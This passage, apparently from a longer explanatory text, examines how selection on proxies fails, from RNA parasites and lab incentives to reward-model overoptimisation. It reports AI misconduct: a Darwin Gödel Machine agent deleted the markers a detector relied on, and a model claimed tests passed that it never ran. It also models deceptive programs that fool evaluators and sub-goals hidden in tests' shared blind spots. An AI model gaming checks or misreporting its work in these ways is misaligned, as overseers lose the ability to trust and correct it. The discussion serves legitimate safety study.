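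In 1995, Stewart Wilson introduced XCS, a classifier system in which each rule predicts how much reward its action will bring. A rule's fitness depends on the accuracy of its predictions instead of its earnings. The rule that always turns left might predict 500, but it will be wrong by 500 every time. The correct rule accurately predicts 100, so XCS keeps it and tends to eliminate the overgeneral one. *Rule Fitness and Pathology in Learning Classifier Systems* attributes much of XCS's advantage over strength-based systems to how they treat overgeneral rules.

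XCS still uses its rules' predictions to choose actions that bring high rewards, so the system as a whole pursues reward even though its rules survive by being accurate. It can also keep rules that correctly predict no reward. These take up space but do little harm, because the system normally avoids the actions they describe.

Credit can go to the wrong part even if no part is cheating. *Compuchemical Economies* (Somers, 2010) describes a model by Padgett, Lee and Collier in which firms use rules to turn one product into another and pass the results to their neighbours. After each successful exchange, the model copies one of the two rules involved and deletes another rule at random. If it copies the supplier's rule, busy suppliers can multiply until they drive out the customers they depend on. Copying the customer's rule makes stable production loops much more likely, because plentiful rules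 help scarce ones recover.

### Property rights in an artificial economy

Baum and Durdanovic tried to design a system in which a part could become richer only by helping the whole. They called it Hayek, after the economist Friedrich Hayek. Its parts, called agents, are small programs that each hold some money. At every step, the agents bid in an auction for ownership of the "world", which in one task is a set of coloured blocks that must be arranged to match a target stack.

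Each agent works out what it would do to the blocks, estimates the value of the result, and bids that amount or all its money, whichever is less. The highest bidder pays the previous owner and makes its moves. It then receives any reward for solving the puzzle, as well as the winning bid in the next auction. Agents that become rich enough create altered copies of themselves, and Hayek removes any agent whose money falls below its starting capital.

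Suppose an agent buys the world for 6 and leaves the blocks in such a mess that no other agent will pay more than 4 for it. The agent loses 2, and if it keeps doing this it will go out of business. An agent that makes a useful first move can earn money even if another agent completes the puzzle, because later agents will pay more for a world that is closer to a solution. The owner can also keep the world by outbidding the other agents, which costs it nothing because it pays itself.

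The Hayek system has three conditions: everything is owned by some agent, all trades are voluntary, and every payment by one agent goes to another. Baum and Durdanovic argue that if agents make only profitable trades under these conditions, a newcomer can earn money only by increasing the total reward that the system receives from outside. Agents that make unprofitable trades eventually go broke. Harmful behaviour loses money, so the system needs no way to identify individual parasites. The argument depends on agents being unable to change the rules. Lenat similarly had to protect part of EURISKO's code.

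Hayek solved almost all random block puzzles with target stacks 200 blocks high when it had a function that counted the correctly placed blocks. A neural network with the same function managed only eight blocks, even in an easier version of the task. Without the function, according to Somers, Hayek could solve puzzles only about a quarter as large. Hayek also learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube.

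Baum and Durdanovic then deliberately broke the rules. When agents had some way to create money, the system learned to exploit it instead of solving the puzzles. When too much money leaked out, the economy collapsed and the surviving agents were essentially random. In another test, they made each bidder's chance of winning proportional to its bid instead of always selling to the highest bidder, so an owner could not reliably refuse to sell. Under this rule, Hayek never solved a puzzle of more than six blocks, even with the counting function, and made no progress on the Rubik's cube.

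## Copying and repeated testing as filters

Baum and Durdanovic kept harmful agents out of Hayek by controlling how agents could earn money. Most selection processes have no such rules and depend on simpler steps. Two of these steps, copying and repeated testing, are both called replication. A virus or a cell makes copies of itself, while a laboratory repeats a test to try to reproduce another laboratory's result. Both steps act as filters. Copying removes variants that leave fewer copies than their rivals, and testing removes variants that fail. A misaligned sub-goal can get through either filter if it doesn't affect the number of copies or the test result.

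### RNA in a test tube

In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) created conditions in which a virus's genetic material only had to be copied. They took the RNA that carries the genes of Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, and put it in a test tube with the enzyme that copies it and a supply of building blocks. After 20 minutes they moved a small sample to a fresh tube with the same ingredients, and they repeated this for a total of 74 transfers. They shortened the copying time in stages from 20 minutes to 5 so that fast-copying molecules would dominate each sample.

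In a bacterium, the virus needs genes for its coat and for part of the copying enzyme. In the tube, the researchers supplied the enzyme and the RNA did not need a coat, so these genes only made each molecule slower to copy. RNA that could infect bacteria stopped appearing after the fourth transfer, and no full-length RNA remained by the ninth. The final molecule was 17% of the original length. It produced RNA 2.6 times as fast as the original by weight, and because each molecule was shorter, it produced new molecules about 15 times as fast (2.6/0.17).

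Random fragments of the RNA cannot complete copying, so selection had to keep some parts. According to *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, the final RNA had lost all three of its original genes but still had the sequence the enzyme uses to recognise it. Spiegelman's group also ran the transfers with a little ethidium bromide, a chemical that slows copying. After 25 rounds, the RNA had acquired three mutations and was more resistant to the chemical.

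Making a coat helped the virus produce more copies in a bacterium but reduced the number in the tube, where selection removed the coat genes very quickly. Selection corrected the sub-goal as measured by the number of copies, but conditions were nearly ideal because the genes slowed every round of copying and shorter variants arose easily. Somebody who wanted to preserve a working virus would have lost it by the fifth tube.

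### Parasites and compartments

Spiegelman's RNA did not have to make its own copying enzyme. Before there were cells, some molecules must have copied others, so a molecule could be copied without doing any copying itself. *Primitive Compartmentalization for the Sustainable Replication of Genetic Molecules* considers an RNA that can copy other RNAs. Most mutations that affect this ability destroy it, but the mutant can still serve as a template. It is then a parasite that relies on its neighbours for copying. It can also lose the sequences it no longer needs, which makes it faster to copy.

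In a well-mixed solution, the parasites outcompete the RNAs that copy them, and eventually none of those RNAs are left. Accurate copying solves the error threshold problem but not this one, because a single parasite can spread even if its descendants are perfect copies. *The dynamics of prebiotic take-off* describes a similar collapse in a model where several kinds of RNA each contribute to a shared metabolism. The kind that replicates fastest displaces the others, and the metabolism stops working.

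In 1987, Szathmáry and Demeter proposed a solution called the stochastic corrector model. *Ecology and Evolution in the RNA World* describes how it works. Two kinds of molecule multiply inside a compartment, such as a simple cell, which needs both to grow. One kind copies itself faster than the other. When the compartment reaches a certain size, it splits in two, and each molecule goes into one of the halves at random.

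Suppose a compartment starts with two fast molecules and two slow ones, and grows until it has five fast and three slow. It then splits into halves of four. In six splits out of seven, one half gets two of each kind and the other gets three fast and one slow. In the rest, one half gets only fast molecules and dies. If compartments with an even mixture grow fastest, they leave the most descendants, and the slow molecules persist even though their share shrinks inside every compartment.

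This works because each compartment holds few molecules. A compartment with 500 fast molecules and 300 slow ones would almost never produce a half with an even mixture, because chance fluctuations are much smaller relative to the total. The model therefore needs random division to create differences between compartments, as well as selection to act on them.

According to *Survival of Self-Replicating Molecules under Transient Compartmentalization with Natural Selection*, these ideas were first illustrated experimentally in 2016. That year, Matsumura and colleagues showed that the compartments do not have to reproduce. They put RNA in temporary compartments, let it multiply, mixed the contents together and repeated the cycle, and parasites did not take over.

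Compartments can protect functional RNA because some of them receive no parasites. If compartments receive one parasite each on average, about 37% receive none. Functional RNA can multiply freely in those, and mixing then spreads it among the rest. If the average is five, fewer than 1% receive none, so compartments help most when parasites are still fairly rare. *Sustainability of a Compartmentalized Host-Parasite Replicator System under Periodic Washout-Mixing Cycles* adds that compartments slow the parasites down, but long-term survival also requires some way of purging them, such as periodically washing out part of the population.

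*The first major transition* (Koonin, 2026) argues that early cells carrying genetic molecules could win out only if the copying of those molecules was tied to cell division, which partly suppressed selection for the fastest copying. However, *Parasites Sustain and Enhance RNA-Like Replicators through Spatial Self-Organisation* (Colizzi and Hogeweg, 2016) reports simulations in which strong parasites indirectly helped better replicators to evolve when the molecules were spread out in space.

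### Starting again from one cell

Most animals use an extreme version of the small compartment, because each one grows from a single fertilised egg. Suppose 10% of an animal's egg-producing cells have acquired a mutation that makes them divide too much at the body's expense. Then 10% of the offspring have the mutation in every cell and suffer its full harm, and the rest don't have it. Selection between the offspring can therefore remove the mutation quickly.

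Now suppose the animal reproduced by shedding lumps of 50 randomly chosen cells. About 99.5% of the offspring would include at least one mutant cell, and most would start with about 10% mutant cells. They would all be slightly unhealthy, so selection between them would have little difference to act on, and the mutants would multiply further inside each one.

An animal's development from a single cell also changes what its cells can gain by being selfish. A liver cell leaves no descendants in the next generation, but the animal's eggs or sperm carry nearly the same genes, so a gene that makes liver cells do their job can spread through the eggs or sperm.

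However, some harmful traits get through, including the late-acting mutations and driving genes described earlier. Although a body starts from a single egg cell, that cell contains many mitochondria. A few cancers also spread without going through an egg, such as the facial tumours that Tasmanian devils pass on by biting.

### Programs that design their successors

Biological copying errors are mostly small and random. Harris asks what would happen if AI programs instead designed their own successors, which might have little in common with their designers. He represents the possibilities as an infinite tree, in which each program branches into the programs it might design and no program appears twice. The number of different programs that fit in a terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits, although nearly all of those programs would crash or do nothing useful.

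Program m designs program n with probability Q_nm, which depends only on how program m works. Humans control its fitness f_m, which is the amount of computing power they give to its descendants. They might base this on how well it does some job, or on their impression of it in conversation. If y_m(t) is the amount of program m in generation t, the next generation contains

y_n(t+1) = Σ_m Q_nm f_m y_m(t)

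Fitness may not rise in this model. If every program designs exactly one successor, and each successor is slightly worse than the last, there are no alternatives to select from and fitness can fall to zero. A program can also do very well itself but be bad at designing successors.

Harris therefore measures success by a program's lineage exponent, the long-run growth factor per generation of all its descendants together. This is a geometric mean, so variation between generations lowers it relative to the arithmetic mean. A lineage whose average fitness alternates between 4 and 1 grows by a factor of 4 every two generations. One whose average stays at 2.2 grows by a factor of 4.84 in the same time and eventually takes over, although its average over time is lower (2.2 against 2.5).

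A program's exponent is never lower than that of any of its descendants, so potential never increases along a line of descent. In one of Harris's examples, each program has one better successor and one worse, and the difference halves every generation. The first program has a fitness of 1, and fitness approaches 2 along the line that always takes the better branch. Taking the worse branch at the first step gives a fitness of 0.5, and later descendants can never exceed 1, even if every subsequent step takes the better branch. Selection eventually eliminates every lineage that took the worse branch even once.

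One safeguard requires each program to have at least a fixed probability, η, of designing a successor as fit as itself, which it could do by proposing itself. If f* is the highest fitness the process can reach, this guarantees a long-run growth factor of at least ηf*. When η is 0.1 and f* is 2, the guaranteed factor is only 0.2, and average fitness can still go up and down forever. A successor may match its parent's fitness but then design much worse programs of its own.

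Harris's stronger condition, η-locking, requires that a program have a probability of at least η of making a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and only makes further locked copies. If fitness also has an upper bound, average fitness converges to f*, and almost all programs end up with fitness close to f*.

Suppose, for example, that f* is 2 and η is 0.1, and consider all the locked programs with a fitness above 1.9. They make only copies of themselves, so each grows by a factor of more than 1.9 per generation. Other programs with a fitness of 1.9 or less grow by a factor of at most 1.9. Unlocked programs with a higher fitness lose at least a tenth of their offspring to the locked group, so the population outside that group gains from them by a factor of at most 0.9 × 2, or 1.8. The locked group therefore takes over, and the same reasoning works for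 any threshold between 1.9 and 2.

This theorem describes where the population ends up but not how long it takes to get there. If the locked group grows by a factor of 1.95 per generation and everything else by 1.9, the locked group takes about 530 generations to go from a thousandth of the size of the rest to a thousand times its size. Harris's equations also have no smallest unit of population, so a program counts as reachable even if the chance that any other program designs it is one in a trillion. A developer running a few thousand programs might never see such a program.

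As with Fisher's theorem, the fittest programs may still have a misaligned sub-goal, and locking then preserves it.

If fitness has no upper bound, locking does not work as well. A new program may be so much fitter than everything before it that its offspring make up nearly the whole next generation. Suppose 10% of these offspring are locked copies, 10% are far fitter still and 80% are useless. This can happen in every generation, so average fitness can grow without limit while about 80% of programs have no fitness.

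### Fitness, utility and deception

Harris calls a program's value to people its utility, and lets programs with the same fitness differ in utility. Let μ(f) be the average utility of programs with fitness f. If locking holds, fitness is bounded, and μ has no jumps or infinite values, expected utility converges to μ(f*), the average utility of programs at the highest reachable fitness. The outcome is predictable, but if the fittest programs tend to be harmful, the population becomes harmful.

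If utility has no lower bound, a few bad programs can outweigh all the others. Suppose one program in a million does a billion units of damage and every other program does one unit of good. Average utility is then about −999. Harris's example sets utility equal to the logarithm of fitness, which is minus infinity for a program with zero fitness. Selection can make such programs arbitrarily rare, but expected utility remains minus infinity as long as any exist.

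He also models deception directly by splitting fitness into two parts:

f = f_C + f_D

Here f_C comes from real capability and f_D from deceiving the people who evaluate the program. Harris assumes that a program can have any combination of the two, and that deceptive programs are neither better nor worse at designing capable successors. With locking and bounded fitness, both parts rise to their reachable maximum. If capability can contribute up to 6 and deception up to 2, the most capable honest program has a fitness of 6, and an equally capable program with maximum deception has 8. The ratio of honest to deceptive programs then falls by a quarter every generation, to about 6% of its original value after ten generations.

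Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on objective tasks instead of by human judgement. This would remove the specific advantage of deceiving human evaluators, though he accepts that reward hacking would remain. The coding agents and GenProg exploited automated tests, which shows how serious reward hacking can be. His conclusion about deception also assumes that deceiving doesn't reduce a program's capability. If it did, the fittest programs might be only slightly deceptive or even honest.

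The model leaves out communication between programs, lineages that merge their code, and programs that adapt to what humans or other programs do. It is probably most useful as a warning against assuming that self-improvement must raise fitness, or that higher fitness must help people.

### Repeating studies

Scientists also pass on their methods, mainly by training students who later run their own labs. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) models this as selection among 100 labs, none of which cheats. In each time step one lab closes, and the most successful of ten randomly chosen labs founds a new one with similar methods. Success depends on publications, and journals accept every positive result on a new hypothesis but no negative ones.

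Each lab has a power W, the probability that it detects a true effect, and an effort e between 1 and 100. Its false-positive rate, the probability that it finds an effect that does not exist, is

α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

More effort reduces false positives but slows the work. A lab with effort e starts a study in a given time step with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e. With power fixed at 0.8 and one in ten new hypotheses true, these formulas give the following results for a lab that studies only new hypotheses.

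| | Effort of 75, as at the start | Effort of 1, the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a study per time step | 0.625 | 1 |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 67% |
| Positive results per time step | 0.078 | 0.68 |
| Share of positive results that are false | 36% | 88% |

The careless lab publishes nearly nine times as much, so selection drives effort down. Smaldino and McElreath then gave labs strong reasons to be careful. Labs could always publish an attempt to repeat another lab's study, which earned half as much as a new finding. A lab whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what the finding had earned. Even when half of all studies were repeats, effort still fell to its lowest level, though more slowly.

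"The Natural Selection of Bad Science" explains that the most successful labs are those that cut corners without getting caught, and that catching them all would require repeating every published study several times. The design of the paper's model probably makes catching them harder. Labs last about 100 time steps on average, while the literature available for repetition can hold a million results. Once the literature is full, active labs have produced at most about 1% of it, so most repeats test the work of labs that have already closed. Penalising a closed lab for a failed repeat cannot affect whose methods spread.

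For evidence from real science, Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences between 1960 and 2011. The average chance of detecting a small effect was only 24%, and it showed no sign of improvement despite decades of complaints. This fits their explanation, but they acknowledge that such data cannot show whether selection is responsible or researchers are deliberately responding to incentives.

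*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) describes how a programmer rebuilt this study's model in another language from its published description, without looking at the original code. Most of the results matched, but one did not. In the original simulation where labs could evolve to repeat more or fewer studies, the share of repeats rose slowly from 1% to about 8%. In the new version, it rose to nearly 100% after about 730,000 steps and then fell again.

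The original code mistakenly made every lab repeat studies at the starting rate of 1%, whatever rate it had inherited. Once this is corrected, selection favours repeating studies for a while, because journals always accept the results. But labs do the repeats carelessly too, and once effort is low enough, selection favours careless new research instead. Smaldino and McElreath acknowledged the error in a formal correction (2023) and kept their main conclusion, which the corrected version supports.

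Changing what labs are rewarded for appears to work better than catching their mistakes afterwards. In *Open science and modified funding lotteries*, Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) added research grants to the model, so that labs need money for each study. They compared several ways of awarding grants, including by number of publications and purely at random. A modified lottery, which draws at random from labs whose false-positive rate is below a threshold, reduced false discoveries. It reduced them further when journals also published negative results and reviewers caught more errors.

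Without funding that rewards rigour, better reviewing and the publication of negative results could still reduce false findings in the literature, but they were less likely to improve the labs' methods. Fewer errors were published, but the labs kept making them, so the errors were suppressed rather than corrected. The lottery acts on the methods themselves, but funders need some idea of each lab's false-positive rate, which Smaldino and colleagues admit is difficult to judge.

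### Tests with the same blind spot

Kohrt and colleagues found the mistake in the original code because their version was independent of it. Rerunning the original code would have reproduced the mistake every time. The value of repeated testing depends heavily on this independence.

Suppose that an AI model has a bad sub-goal, and that each test has a 50% chance of detecting it. If the tests are independent, the sub-goal gets through ten of them with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that the sub-goal falls in a blind spot shared by all the tests. Perhaps they all use short conversations, and the sub-goal affects only long ones. The probability of passing all ten becomes

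0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 5.1%

| Number of tests | Passes all, if tests are independent | Passes all, with a 5% chance of a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 52.5% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 5.0% |

When tests can share a blind spot, doubling their number from ten to twenty barely lowers the probability of passing them all. Halving the chance of a blind spot would reduce the probability of passing ten tests from 5.1% to about 2.6%. An AI developer deciding whether to release a model would therefore learn more from one test of a different kind than from ten more of the same kind.

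Copying makes the problem worse. If developers start with many models that have bad sub-goals, about 98% of those that pass the first ten tests have sub-goals in the tests' blind spot. If the developers then copy the survivors to build new models, another ten tests of the same kind will remove fewer than 2% of the bad ones. This happened with Ofria's digital organisms, where the mutants that got past his test halted on the fixed inputs it always used.

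In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated populations of AI models in which test scores determine which models contribute to the next generation. Each model has a set of "beliefs", and each belief has an effect on the test score and a separate true value to the world. A belief is deceptive if it raises the score but has negative true value. When score effect and true value were uncorrelated, a quarter of beliefs were deceptive at the start, and selection on the score raised this to about 35%. When they were perfectly correlated, there were no deceptive beliefs.

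Selecting more strongly on the same test barely changed the final share of deceptive beliefs, which stayed between 19% and 21% across a wide range of selection strengths. Eicher also tried changing the tests over time. Adding questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs did not help by itself, and it lowered the models' average true value. Making scores track true value more closely reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points. Doing both, in a population where new beliefs also appeared by mutation, reduced it by 8.7 points and raised true value.

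These beliefs are just pairs of numbers, so the percentages are no guide to real models. Eicher also did not test the changes two at a time, so it is unclear whether the best result needed all three.

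## When the measure selected for is itself a proxy

The models in Eicher's simulation survived by doing well on a test that only partly tracked their true value. Most scores that people select on have this weakness. An employer, for example, can observe how a candidate interviews but not how she will work next year. Whether selecting harder gives people more or less of what they want depends on the kind of error in the score.

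### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that people had conflated under this name.

Regressional Goodhart happens because an imperfect measure contains noise, so selecting for a high score partly selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall players tend to be better, but the tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best.

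In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may be accurate in ordinary weather but read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. A rule that predicts storm damage from the gauge's readings will then fail in the worst storms.

Causal Goodhart occurs when the person using the measure acts in a way that breaks its link with the goal. For example, pupils who know more usually get better grades, but a teacher who simply raises everyone's grades doesn't increase what they know.

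Adversarial Goodhart involves someone else with different aims. According to a story about colonial India, the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. Manheim and Garrabrant call the story only supposedly historical.

Any process that selects by a score can produce regressional and extremal failures. Adversarial failures normally involve an agent with a goal, but a mutation can have much the same effect by accident, as when some of Ofria's digital organisms stalled in his test.

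### The best of a thousand

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Let each candidate's score be its true value plus an error. Both follow a standard bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they are independent. The score then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard bell curve is about 3.24 on average, so the best score is about 3.24 × 1.41, or 4.6. True value and error vary equally, so each contributes half of it. The general rule for a candidate with score s is

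E(true value | s) = s × Var(true value) / [Var(true value) + Var(error)]

| Number of candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Error in winner's score | True value if one could select on it directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

Stronger selection widens the gap between the score and the true value, from 1.1 to 3.4 in the table, but it also raises the true value. Someone who takes the winner's score at face value will overestimate the true value by more as the group grows, but will still do better by choosing from a larger group. The winner is also very unlikely to be harmful. Among candidates who score 4.6, fewer than one in a thousand have a true value below zero.

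The error can be luck on the day or a lasting trait that raises the score without adding value, and the difference matters a lot when a process copies its winners. If the winner's error was luck, its copies will score about 2.3 on a retest. If it was a trait, they will score 4.6 every time and nothing will look wrong. For both Harris's deceptive programs and the careless labs in Smaldino and McElreath's model, the error comes from a heritable trait.

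### When the error has a heavy tail

Very large errors are extremely rare on a bell curve. Suppose instead that one candidate in 100,000 has a trick that adds 20 to its score and nothing to its true value, with everything else as before. A group of 1,000 will almost certainly contain no candidate with the trick, so its winner still has a true value of about 2.3. A group of a million will contain about ten, and the winner will be the best of only those ten, with a true value of about 1.1. Having a thousand times as many candidates roughly halves the winner's true value.

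With far more candidates, the true value would rise again, because more of the candidates to choose from would have the trick. But it might not rise if there are always larger and rarer tricks to find. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of large values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. For example, suppose an error exceeds x with probability 1/x³. The error then exceeds 10 once in a thousand times, while a true value that follows the bell curve does so less than once in 10²³ times, so a candidate that scores 10 almost certainly does so because of error.

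In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove what happens to the average true value of candidates accepted for scoring above a threshold, as that threshold rises without limit. If the error in the score has a heavy tail and the true value has a sufficiently lighter one, the average falls back to that of the whole population. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, the average grows without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the outcome is determined by the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the true goal. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which optimising the measure too far is useless, from a strong one, under which it is harmful.

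Kwa and colleagues assume in their two threshold results that error and true value are independent, though they admit this seems false in practice. A trick that fools a grader may well take effort away from the real task, and selection would then produce a worse outcome than no selection. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a formal treatment that doesn't assume independence.

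### Overoptimising a reward model

The first careful measurements came from language models. Developers often want a chatbot to give answers that people like, but asking people about every answer would cost too much. So they ask people which of two answers is better, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. They then optimise the chatbot against the reward model's predictions. The reward model is a proxy for people's judgement, learned from a limited number of examples.

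Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far optimising against a proxy can go before it does harm. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and treated its preferences as the truth. They trained smaller proxy reward models on those preferences, optimised against the proxies, and checked how the gold model scored the results.

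They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the chatbot itself. To measure how far the answers had moved from the original chatbot's, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if two systems produce the same answers with the same probabilities and grows as they differ. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for the best of 1,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

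Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α and β depend on the proxy and the method. With both methods, the gold score rises, peaks and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at a d of 2.5, which means choosing among about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 answers, and it held when they tested it with up to 60,000.

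The best-of-a-thousand calculation shows that bell-curve noise cannot explain a fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to extremal Goodhart. For instance, longer answers might always be better in the comparisons used for training, so training would teach the proxy to reward length. The chatbot would then write answers longer than any in those comparisons, and the extra length would not improve them.

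Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. A larger chatbot did not overoptimise more than a smaller one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that learn from comparisons without training a separate reward model. Correcting for length did not stop overoptimisation in these methods and may have made it worse.

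Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow, the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min{log M, K}

The square root of a logarithm also appears in the best-of-a-thousand example, because the highest of M draws from a bell curve grows approximately as √(2 log M). Comparisons only help find good answers among those they cover, so having a limited number of them limits the gain, however hard the developers optimise. The formula also suggests that the amount of optimisation, K, should grow about as fast as log M. If K grows more slowly, the developers waste some data, and if it grows faster, they risk overoptimising.

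A gold model with 70 billion parameters judged up to 300,000 pairs of answers, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were trained on its choices. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 57% for a formula with gain proportional to M. But plain log M explained 99.0%, and the researchers could not statistically distinguish it from the original formula for that proxy. The evidence is therefore stronger for steeply diminishing returns than for the square root.

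Both experiments use one model's preferences as the truth, so they measure the gap between the proxy and that gold model, but not any gap between what people choose in a comparison and what they want. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that their curves may not hold for models that can.

### Staying close to the original

Developers often add a penalty that grows with the chatbot's distance from the original, measured by KL divergence. They hope the reward model's errors are small for answers like those seen in its training. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

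Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail completely if the reward has a heavy tail. Suppose the original chatbot's answers earn a reward above x with probability 1/x³. If the chatbot is changed so that 1% of its answers earn at least 1,000 and the rest stay the same, the average reward rises by at least 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.15. If instead one answer in 10,000 earns at least 100,000, the average still rises by at least 10, and the KL divergence is about 0.002. A chatbot can therefore earn any average reward while remaining almost identical to the original and no more useful.

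This proves that such chatbots exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the KL divergence would grow together. They also looked at the rewards that two open-source reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts. Most of the distributions looked light-tailed, though one was ambiguous. When they searched for text that one of the models overrated, the best they found was so unlikely that using it for 1% of answers would produce a KL divergence of 13, while raising the average reward by less than 0.03.

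The test is reassuring about those two models, which were small even by 2024 standards. Scores from running code, or from an agent's results in the outside world, could have much heavier tails.

### An agent that deleted the evidence

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies selection to whole programs over many generations. It starts with one coding agent and prompts it to improve its own code. The system tests each new version on programming problems and keeps it in an archive if it can still edit code. It then picks parents from the archive, favouring high scorers and those with few offspring. The language model inside the agents stays fixed while the surrounding software, such as the tools for editing files, evolves.

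After 80 rounds, the share of problems solved on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, had risen from 20% to 50%. Much of this gain was real skill, because when Zhang and colleagues tested the best agent on a different collection that wasn't used to select it, it solved 28.9% of the problems, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. In this case, the score was a good enough proxy that selecting for it produced something people wanted.

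Zhang and colleagues then gave the system another task. The language model sometimes pretended to use a tool, writing out both a command and its result without running anything. It once claimed that all its tests had passed when it had run none. To detect this, they had the software insert markers whenever an agent really used a tool. An agent could score at most 2, and it lost points if the markers turned up in the model's ordinary text, because that showed the model was imitating a tool.

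One agent scored 1.67 legitimately, after its ancestors had tried several ways of detecting pretended tool use and removing it from the output. Another scored 2.0 after only two modifications by deleting the code that inserted the markers the detector relied on, despite instructions to leave the markers alone. The model still pretended to use tools, but the detector could no longer detect this.

The system favours high scorers as parents, so the agent that disabled the detector was more likely to be chosen than the one that partly solved the problem. Zhang and colleagues found the deletion by reading the changes to the code. They had hidden the scoring functions from the agents during self-modification because they had found that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the functions were visible, but hiding them did not prevent it entirely. They warn that if a benchmark omits something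 people care about, a self-improving system could amplify the misalignment from one generation to the next.

### Selection among Eicher's beliefs

Eicher studied that kind of amplification with simulated beliefs, which count as deceptive if they raise the test score but have negative true value. The correlation between score and true value, ρ, describes how good the test is. If both follow bell curves centred on zero, the share of deceptive beliefs before any selection is

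1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

The share is 25% when the test is unrelated to true value, 16.7% when their correlation is 0.5, and 10.2% when it is 0.8, so even with a rather good test, about one belief in ten starts on the wrong side.

In another version, beliefs come from three clusters. Benign beliefs average 0.7 for both score and value. Neutral ones average 0.2 for score and 0.1 for value, and deceptive ones average 0.7 for score but −0.7 for value. Eicher ran each setting 50 times. Deceptive beliefs made up an average of 32% of the final population when 10% of beliefs were drawn from the deceptive cluster, and 55% when 50% were.

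The jump from 10% to 32% overstates the effect of selection. The 10% counts only beliefs from the deceptive cluster, while the 32% counts every belief with a positive score and a negative value, including many from the neutral cluster, whose average value is barely above zero. Selection should still raise the deceptive share somewhat, because the test removes neutral beliefs but cannot separate deceptive beliefs from benign ones, which score equally well. If the starting pool is 10% deceptive, 45% benign and 45% neutral, removing all the neutral beliefs raises the deceptive share to 10/55, or 18%.

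Stronger selection barely changed the share of deceptive beliefs and made little difference to true value. In Eicher's main comparison, a model that scores 0.1 higher than another is about 1.1 times as likely to become a parent at the weakest setting and about 4.5 times as likely at the strongest. Across this range, the final true value varied only between 0.17 and 0.23 in the version with bell curves, and between −0.08 and −0.05 in the version with clusters.

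The likely reason is that offspring in these runs were exact copies. Selection could only act on the models that existed at the start, so stronger selection mainly produced the same outcome sooner. When Eicher let new beliefs appear by mutation, strong selection had more variation to act on, and at the strongest setting the average score rose from 0.70 to 0.96. But in the runs with mutation, the true value fell slightly as selection became stronger, from −0.058 to −0.083.

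This is one author's model, and it makes large simplifications. In it, beliefs do not interact, nearly all of them keep the same value forever, every evaluator uses the same criteria, and no belief is so harmful that people notice and withdraw the model that holds it. The results also depend on where Eicher put the clusters, and Eicher acknowledges that the starting distributions may not resemble real ones.

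### Runaway sexual selection

Selection on proxies also happens in nature. A female bird can see a male's tail but not his genes. Suppose males with longer tails are at first slightly healthier. Females that prefer long tails then have healthier young, and the preference spreads.

Ronald Fisher pointed out that once many females prefer long tails, a long tail is an advantage simply because it attracts mates. A choosy female has sons that inherit the tail and daughters that inherit the preference, so the genes for both tend to occur together. Selection for longer tails therefore also strengthens the preference. This can continue after long tails have stopped indicating health, and even after they have begun to make males easier for predators to catch.

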